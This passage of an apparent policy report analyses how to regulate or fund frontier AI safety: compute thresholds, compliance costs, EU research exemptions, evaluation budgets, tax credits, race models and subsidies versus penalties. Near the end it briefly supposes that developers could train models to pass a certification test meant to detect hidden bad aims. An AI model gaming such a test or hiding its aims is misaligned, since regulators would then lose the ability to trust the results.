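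A fixed compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. Better algorithms and more computing time per answer already let small models do more, and developers can train small models on a large model's answers (distillation). A dangerous ability might therefore appear in a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Suppose a small company trains a model on virus research with 10^24 operations, for about $1 million in 2023 prices. None of the three state laws would require the company to test the model, even if it could help a novice make a pathogen. The California legislature acknowledged this possibility in SB 53's findings and left it for later legislation. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports a similar warning from the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, which adds that a threshold based on computing costs could also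 cover harmless systems.

A cheap first check would suit small companies better than a lower threshold for everyone, which would burden many harmless developers to find a few dangerous ones. For example, a law could require anyone who trains a model on detailed pathogen data to run a short standard test, with full testing only if the result is worrying. The EU's approach of letting the Commission add a particular model to its list also works, but only if officials hear about the model in time.

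Automation could weaken the case for high thresholds. If software did 90% of the compliance work for free, the start-up's bill would fall from $421,500 to about $42,000, or 6% of its yearly spending. Frazier argues that if compliance cost almost nothing, there would be little reason to exempt anyone from regulation. But a requirement for human testers would remain expensive.

### Evidence from other regulated fields

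The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the most studied recent example. It restricts how companies use personal data, and most of its duties apply to small companies as well as large ones.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and developers launch them, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps. This estimate is less certain than the counts because it depends on the model, though the counts give popular and abandoned apps equal weight.

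The fall in new apps is the more worrying result for AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the long-run harm of state AI rules is the products that never appear, which are hard to count. The app study is a rare attempt to count such missing products. Cato also notes that dozens of small businesses and start-ups in Colorado objected to that state's AI law, which put duties on developers and users.

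*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the GDPR took effect. A week afterwards, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration, a measure of how far a few big companies dominate a market, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising.

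In that study, small suppliers lost business because of their customers' choices, regardless of the suppliers' own compliance costs. The same could happen in AI even under a law that exempts small developers. A bank worried about regulators might buy from a company with a large legal department and a published safety framework because that choice would be easier to defend.

American evidence on how regulatory costs vary with firm size is mixed. The National Association of Manufacturers (2023) estimated the cost of federal rules by combining a survey of manufacturers with government agencies' own estimates. Its figure for manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees, quoted in Reason's *Federal Regulatory Compliance Costs $2 Trillion Annually* (2026), was $50,100 per employee per year, compared with about $29,000 for the average manufacturer. These numbers fit the idea of a fixed cost, but they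 come from an industry group that campaigns against regulation, and they cover every kind of federal rule, including pollution limits.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses detailed records of employees' occupations from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each workplace's wage bill spent on compliance. The 1.34% average that O'Keefe and Frazier cite comes from this study. The share was highest in workplaces with about 500 employees and lower in both smaller and larger ones. Exemptions for small firms could explain part of that pattern. But the estimates cover only a firm's own staff, so they leave out the outside lawyers that small firms often use.

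Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, says some of them have spent $300,000 or more complying with American state privacy laws, plus $60,000 for each additional state. These figures are not averages, but $60,000 is more than the start-up in the example spends in a month. That is a good reason for states to have consistent rules wherever small firms must comply.

This evidence is most relevant to AI rules without a size threshold, such as China's filing requirements. It is of little use for estimating the direct cost of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act to small firms, because those measures exempt nearly all of them. It also may not apply to developers just above the thresholds, which are far bigger than the small manufacturers and app makers in these studies.

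### Whether large companies want rules that shut out rivals

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Critics of AI safety laws argue that the biggest developers support regulation because they can afford to comply and their rivals can't. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the American Innovators Network's campaign page against the RAISE Act, warns that the law would "crush small startups with compliance burdens".

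There is some evidence for the suspicion that large companies support regulation because it disadvantages smaller competitors. Anthropic supported SB 53 and was one source of the Illinois audit requirement, while OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law. Both companies already do much of what these rules would require. Google and Facebook gained market share after the GDPR, although that doesn't show that they wanted the law.

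The frontier laws fit the accusation less well. A company that wanted to exclude start-ups would push for low thresholds and an expensive licence, and the state laws contain neither. They place most of their duties on the companies accused of seeking an advantage. The FRONTIER Act would also reserve its most demanding assessments for the largest developers. Many big technology companies have opposed regulation too, and industry lobbying helped weaken SB 53. The claim that regulation crushes start-ups is wrong for New York's final law, at least in terms of direct costs.

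Which clauses a company asks for is a more useful guide than its motives, which are hard to prove and can be mixed, since a company can sincerely want safer AI and also expect to profit from the rules. A large developer that sells access to its models would benefit from strict limits on publishing weights, which would hurt rivals that give models away. Its support for those limits should get more scrutiny than its support for incident reports, which cost everyone little.

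Large companies can also gain influence through technical standards. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, publishes much of the guidance on testing. If auditors came to accept only the leading companies' methods, a mid-sized competitor might have to copy an expensive procedure even if a cheaper one worked as well. Including universities and smaller developers in writing the standards would reduce this risk.

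### When publishing research ends an exemption

Few universities can afford a training run that reaches the American laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, so these laws rarely affect them. New York also exempts university research and Empire AI, a consortium that gives New York researchers shared computing. SB 53 has no such exemption.

The EU's AI Act creates more difficulty because some of its rules depend on what a system does rather than on its size. The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and development before a product reaches the market.

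Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that researchers can lose this protection by publishing their work. Suppose a doctoral student builds a program that ranks job applicants in order to study discrimination:

1. While the student uses it only inside the university, the research exemption applies.
2. If a research partner elsewhere uses it for the same study, the exemption should still apply.
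3. If the student uploads the code, weights and an online demonstration with the finished paper, a regulator could decide that the student has placed a hiring system on the market. The fact that it is free doesn't settle the matter, since the Act also covers free products.

The student might then have to meet every requirement for a high-risk system, including risk management and documentation for as long as people can download it. Wernick and Meding argue that the exemption covers putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and that uploading files may not count as research. Yet major conferences encourage authors to publish code and models so that others can check the results. ICML, which published Wernick and Meding's paper, also requires authors to comply with the Act.

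The student could reasonably reply that the Act applies to products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and that a free upload from a university may not be commercial. The student could also point out that the high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, and that this program is meant for studying discrimination. The Act also exempts open-source systems, but not high-risk ones.

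These replies would probably succeed for an ordinary university project, but the outcome is less predictable when a company pays for part of the research or hopes to use the results. Wernick and Meding point out that research with a product in mind fails the "sole purpose" test. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million, so a cautious university lawyer might advise against publishing even if a fine is very unlikely. Other scientists would then find it harder to check the work.

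Lawmakers have until December 2027, when the duties for hiring systems begin, to clarify the exemption. They could state that publishing a model alongside a scientific paper does not place it on the market. The exemption would need limits, since Google and Meta also publish research. Wernick and Meding accept that a generous exemption could let companies avoid their obligations. Lawmakers could exempt the publication but apply the Act in full to anyone who later offers the system to customers.

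### Testing models on a university budget

Academics also test other people's models, and their main obstacle is money. Running one agent through PaperBench, a test in which it tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Hugging Face estimates that testing six models three times each, as a publishable comparison might require, would cost more than $150,000.

Testing can also put researchers in breach of companies' terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A company that detects such an attempt may close the account without asking why. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and not to suspend their accounts.

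Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone. SB 53 has no comparable protection, but it doesn't count giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it as a release. A developer can therefore let a university test an unfinished model without first publishing a transparency report.

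Governments have offered researchers computing power, but much of it is still only planned. California's SB 53 creates a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, preferably at the University of California. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the consortium's 14 members must report by 1 January 2027, and this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. A federal bill sponsored by Representative Obernolte would go further and establish the National AI Research Resource. The resource would give American researchers and students computing power, datasets and places to test AI systems, according to PolicyRisk's *CREATE AI Act of 2025*.

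Public chips would help most with training small models and studying models with published weights. They would help much less with testing the most capable commercial models, which run on their developers' own computers. In the PaperBench example, about $8,000 of the $9,500 is the fee for using the model, so a university with free chips would still pay most of the bill. To test these models, researchers need free or discounted access from the developers, or grants that cover the fees.

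## Paying for safety instead of requiring it

A government can reduce risk without giving developers new duties by spending money on safety. It can pay a university's testing fees, fund research, public testers and better defences, or offer tax credits. Developers remain free to train and release what they like, and they avoid most compliance costs because taxpayers pay instead. But a developer with no interest in safety can turn the money down and carry on as before.

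### What governments already pay for

In October 2026 the British government announced about £600 million in funding, largely for defences against health and security threats from AI, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). The table also includes figures from Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

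| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing frontier models |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect biological threats |
| Countermeasures | £65 million | Protection against pathogens |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Cyber defence |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber defence |

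These items total £415 million, of which only £120 million goes to the body that tests models. The rest should help no matter which model an attacker uses.

Companies are contributing too. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for their models. The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British safety researchers $250 million of computing over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). Gifts like these cost the companies less than their face value because the normal price includes profit. Recipients also can't use them to pay salaries.

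CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a fifth of what a national commission had recommended in 2021. Probably little of it went to safety. FAS's *Trust Issues* finds that about 6% of the National Science Foundation's AI funding went to robustness (keeping a model reliable when inputs change or someone attacks it) and only about 2% to interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its answers).

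The federal government can spend more when it chooses to. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies committed over $5 billion to 278 projects that use AI to speed up science. The New Lines Institute (2026) wants $1.5 billion over five years for research that combines machine learning with explicit logical rules, to make AI reliable enough for safety-critical work. That would be $300 million a year, or 30 times CAISI's budget.

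Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the market won't pay for enough safety research and that charities are too small to make up the difference. A company that discovers a better safety method bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the result. The group points to the National Institutes of Health, whose grants increased innovation in biotechnology without displacing private investment. The comparison may make public funding look more promising than it is, though, because a trial can show whether a drug works, while safety researchers often can't tell whether a method has worked. Some of them would rather do without public money because they fear officials would fund whatever is easiest to measure.

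### Rewards for safer developers

Governments can also pay developers to make AI safer. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes a set of rewards and argues that they suit American politics because members of Congress don't have to defend a restriction on American companies.

One reward is a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies tax relief for work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of new drugs. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed which projects they chose. Arbel thinks AI companies also have the money for safety research but prioritize other projects, and notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%. With an illustrative 20% credit, a $10 million safety project would cost a company $8 million, while a $10 million product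 feature would still cost $10 million.

Companies could relabel ordinary product development as safety research, since work that makes a model follow instructions better can count as either. Arbel accepts this concern and proposes audits, but thinks it would be irrational for rich companies to design elaborate schemes for a modest subsidy. That seems too optimistic, because relabelling doesn't take an elaborate scheme. If a company already spends $500 million on work that could pass as safety research, it could claim a $100 million credit without doing anything new. A credit that applied only to increases in spending over previous years would waste less money.

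Arbel would also give customers a credit of, say, 10% on AI services that pass a safety certification. Foreign developers would have a reason to seek certification too, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. The credit might be expensive, although Arbel calls the whole package low-cost. If all of Anthropic's customers qualified, their credits alone would cost about $8.1 billion a year (10% of the company's annual revenue of about $81 billion), more than twice the federal budget for non-defence AI research.

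Procurement, or government purchasing, is cheaper because the government needs the products anyway. Under Arbel's "AI Safety Charter", developers that lead on safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. Arbel also suggests a presidential medal for about three organisations a year. A similar American award for quality has no cash prize, yet a government-commissioned analysis estimated its benefits at 820 times its cost. That estimate may be too high, since companies that compete for a quality award were probably improving already.

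Arbel's main historical example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo made standard in 1959 and let its competitors copy. It shows that a company can act before the law requires it, but also that waiting for others to follow can be slow. Three-point belts took decades to become the norm, and American law began requiring seat belts in new cars in 1968.

### Defences against any model

Tests and development limits reach only developers that a government can identify, whereas defences also work against models that are stolen, foreign or too small to meet any coverage threshold. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, concludes that controls on dangerous capabilities can weaken over time even if the policy stays the same. Controls can delay harm, but in the long run safety depends more on controlling whatever else an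 attacker needs to cause harm with a model. For a biological attack that could be laboratory supplies, and for a cyberattack it is the flaws in the targeted software.

Brian Jackson of RAND recommends stronger cyber defences for power grids, telecommunications and other infrastructure, and manual systems that can take over if the AI fails. Data centres would also need a way to cut off one customer's misbehaving AI without shutting down everyone else's. Such backups cost money every year and make normal operations less efficient.

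Jackson also explains why businesses may spend too little on their own. When firms share networks, an attack can still reach a careful firm through a careless one, so each has less reason to pay. Public money can help. For example, a grant to the volunteers who maintain a widely used piece of free software protects every company that uses it, while a company that paid for the work alone would get only part of the benefit.

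The money has to cover fixing flaws as well as finding them. Suppose a programme finds 1,000 flaws a month but the people who maintain the software can fix only 300. Doubling the budget for finding flaws would just make the backlog grow faster, while spending the same money on maintainers could clear it.

### RAND's break-even test

Nobody knows how much a large research programme would reduce the danger. RAND has therefore used break-even analysis to study a major national investment in trustworthy AI, estimating how well the programme would have to work to be worth its cost. The study uses various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026).

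In its simplest form, the programme breaks even when:

Reduction in the probability of a catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe = cost of the programme

Suppose the programme costs $10 billion, about three times what the US government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. It would break even if it cut the probability of a pandemic costing $1 trillion by one percentage point, for example from 5% to 4%. For a $10 trillion disaster, a cut of a tenth of a point would be enough. If the research also made AI reliable enough for hospitals to use more widely, the programme could break even with a smaller reduction in risk.

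This makes a large programme look reasonable to anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously. But the calculation gives only the reduction in risk needed to break even, and the research might achieve nothing. It also doesn't rank the programme against other policies. A testing law that cost $1 billion, for example, would need only a tenth of the effect to break even. An October 2025 RAND report applies the same kind of reasoning to different ways of preventing, limiting and responding to AI disasters, which is more useful to a government with a fixed budget.

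### When cheaper computing makes AI less safe

Governments often help AI companies by making computing cheaper, and a company could spend the savings on safety or on a more powerful model. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a race to work out which effect is stronger.

In the model, each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning the race equals its share of all the companies' performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which hurts everyone. Two formulas describe what the computing power produces:

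Performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

Safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety means the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster. A and B are constants for how productive the company is. The exponent α is an elasticity, meaning that safety rises by about α% when computing for safety rises by 1%. β is the corresponding elasticity for performance. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as the model gets more capable.

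If a company increases both kinds of computing by 1%, the extra safety work raises safety by α%, but the extra performance lowers it by θ × β%. More expensive computing makes companies buy less of both. When the companies are identical, it therefore raises safety if and only if:

θ × β > α

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. A subsidy then makes computing so cheap that the company uses four times as much for each purpose. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 6.4 to 1, or 86%. If θ is 0.5, they rise to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. Nobody has a good measurement of θ, so it is unclear whether the subsidy would make a disaster more or less likely.

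Subsidising only one company can also reduce safety. If the subsidy makes that company slightly stronger, its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. A very large subsidy has the opposite effect, because the rival can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a company that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduces safety. This counts against giving cheap computing to whichever company has the best reputation.

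The model has only one round, and companies can't drop out. The prize is the same size however good the winning AI model is, and the case for a very large subsidy depends on this assumption. If a better AI model earned more money, the leader would have a reason to keep spending on performance even without a rival. Jensen and colleagues solved the model on a computer for many chosen values, so their results are patterns rather than general proofs.

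### Paying for effort or for results

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of later work by the same team, compares three more targeted policies. A government could subsidise only safety research, subsidise only companies that meet a safety standard, or penalise companies that fail to meet it. All three promote safety better than a subsidy that companies can spend as they like. The conditional subsidy and the penalty can be significantly more cost-effective than the subsidy for safety research, and can produce significantly more safety.

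The summary gives no figures, but a simplified example shows why this could happen. Suppose a company would spend $100 million on safety work anyway, but would need to spend $125 million to meet the standard.

| Policy | Company's response | Extra safety work | Government pays | Effect on the company's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% off all safety work | Does $110 million of work | $10 million | $33 million | Saves $23 million |
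| $30 million for meeting the standard | Meets it | $25 million | $30 million | Gains $5 million |
| $30 million penalty for missing it | Meets it | $25 million | Nothing except the cost of checks | Loses $25 million |

Most of the discount pays for work the company would have done anyway. The conditional subsidy wastes less because the company gets nothing until it does more. The penalty costs taxpayers least, which is why companies oppose penalties and lobby for subsidies.

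The standard must apply to a company's safety after it receives the money. If officials picked companies that already seemed safe, those companies could become less careful afterwards, and the others might behave more recklessly to keep up. The level of the standard matters too. In this example, with a standard of $100 million, $30 million would be spent for nothing. In the game studied by Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum could even make a product less safe.

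Companies in a race might accept penalties more willingly than this suggests. Each may want to be more careful but fear that a rival will take advantage, so a penalty on both lets both slow down. But a 2021 study that Jensen and colleagues cite found that taxes on unsafe development can also suppress useful innovation. Subsidies for safe development did not do this in the study's model.

### Why a tax on harm falls short

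Economists usually recommend taxing a company for the damage it does to others, so that it considers the damage when it decides what to sell. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that this may not work for AI, because a developer may believe its model is much safer than the regulator thinks, and the regulator can't see that belief.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $500 million. The regulator sees a 10% chance that the model will cause $8 billion in damage, so it expects $800 million of harm and would prefer no release. The developer puts the chance at 2%. If the law makes developers pay for damage afterwards, the developer expects to pay $160 million and releases the model. A regulator that knew the developer's estimate could correct for the developer's optimism by charging five times the damage, but the developer has a strong incentive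 to keep that estimate private.

The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance equal to its own estimate of $800 million, which would stop the release. But an optimistic developer expects a trial to reassure the regulator and lower the tax, so it may run a larger trial than it should and expose more people to harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. First, the regulator either approves the model immediately or orders a trial and decides how many people will take part. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to allow full release or withdraw the model. This is the kind of approval regulation that Carpenter and Ezell describe. Britain's financial regulator has let firms try new products on limited groups of customers since 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar schemes.

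Larger trials are more likely to produce useful information. The model gives the chance as:

Chance of useful information = (number of users in the trial ÷ number needed for certainty)^α

This α is unrelated to the one in the race model. If a trial needs 10,000 users to be certain of producing useful information and α is 0.5, a trial with 2,500 users has a 50% chance of producing it.

The approach suits risks such as fraud or political polarisation better than weapons. The model assumes that harm to others grows with the number of users and that a developer can withdraw a product after the trial. But a single user could start a pandemic, and nobody can recall published weights. For dangers like these, trusted testers would have to run the trial. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure to release before a rival.

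### More money or more time

People who fear that superintelligence could destroy humanity disagree about whether to campaign for more research funding or for rules that slow AI down. A rough formula from an online discussion in 2024 compares the two:

Progress in making AI safe = T × √N

T is the time available and N is the number of trained researchers. Doubling the time doubles progress, but doubling the number of researchers increases it only about 1.4 times, because some work can't go faster with more people. The table starts with a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers who have five years.

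| Policy | Years | Researchers | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 1,000 | 158 |
| Twice as many researchers | 5 | 2,000 | 224 |
| Twice as much time, while more people train | 10 | 2,000 | 447 |
| Eight times as many researchers | 5 | 8,000 | 447 |

Extra time looks much more valuable than extra researchers, but it also costs more. In the original argument, spending on AI safety is up to $0.2 billion a year, and eight times the money is assumed to buy eight times the researchers. That would cost an extra $1.4 billion a year, or $7 billion over five years. The argument's guess for doubling the time available is that it could cost AI companies $5 trillion. Voters and politicians may mind losing future income less than spending money now. But even if losing $100 of future income is only as unpopular as spending $1, winning support for the delay would be as hard as winning support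 for $50 billion of spending, about seven times the cost of the extra researchers.

The formula helps show what the disagreement depends on, but its numbers are poorly supported. Nobody has measured whether progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, N. If it grew with N^0.3 instead, matching the delay would take about 20 times as many researchers rather than eight times as many. More funding also can't quickly produce thousands of trained specialists. The simple version treats every year alike, but the fuller version allows research to become more productive as AI advances, which fits Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have gained little.

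Comparing payments with requirements matters most if campaigners have to choose between them, but in practice the two compete less than the debate suggests. Legislators usually pass budgets separately from rules, so those who vote for a grant can still vote for a testing law. In June 2023, Jason Matheny, RAND's president, asked Congress for both research funding and tests before release. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) also calls for both a government testing body and the right financial incentives for companies. California's SB 53 combines duties on developers with plans for public computing.

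Campaigners still have to divide their time between rewards and requirements. A government could also use a popular grant programme as an excuse to reject regulation. Arbel instead expects rewards to help researchers develop the standards that later laws need. There is little evidence either way.

### Who pays and who can refuse

| Approach | Who pays | What happens to a developer that ignores safety | Speed | Small firms |
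|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Taxpayers and donors | Nothing | Years | Can apply for grants |
| Public testers | Taxpayers | Nothing, if testing is voluntary | Months to hire and train staff | Get free tests if testers have time |
| Tax credits | Taxpayers | Pays the normal tax | From the next tax year | Gain little if they make no profit |
| Procurement preferences | Taxpayers, through what they buy | Loses government sales | As contracts come up | May not be able to afford certification |
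| Defences | Taxpayers and infrastructure owners | Nothing, but its model can do less harm | Days for a software fix, years for a laboratory | Get the same protection as everyone else |
| Subsidy for meeting a standard | Taxpayers | Misses the subsidy | Once a reliable test exists | Pay a fixed cost to qualify |
| Testing duty with penalties | Developers and their customers | Pays a penalty | Once the law takes effect and testers are ready | Usually exempt if the threshold is high |

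Voluntary rewards work worst on the developers that most need to reduce their risk. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 5% chance, all independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.7%. If only the four careful developers accept a subsidy that cuts their risk to 0.2% each, that chance falls to 5.8%. If a rule instead makes only the fifth developer cut its risk, to 1%, the chance falls further, to 4.9%.

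A rule can still fail if nobody pays the people who enforce it. The EU's AI Office has few staff to use its legal powers, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which has the staff, lacks such powers. A government that required testing without funding testers would mostly have to trust companies' own reports.

Most of the rewards also need a test, because officials can't pay a subsidy for meeting a standard, prefer a safer supplier or certify a service for a tax credit until someone can measure how safe a model is. Arbel wants the certification to cover whether a model is hiding bad aims, which nobody can yet measure reliably. With $30 million depending on the result, companies would also have a strong reason to train their models to pass, so the test would have to be harder to game than one used only to inform a regulator.

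This is a good reason to fund research on measurement early, since both subsidies and penalties depend on it. The research could take years, and frontier models will keep improving in the meantime. Spending on defences doesn't have to wait for a perfect test, because even a rough one can help decide where the money should go. If testers find that a new model is unusually good at breaking into hospital software, the government can pay to repair that software first.
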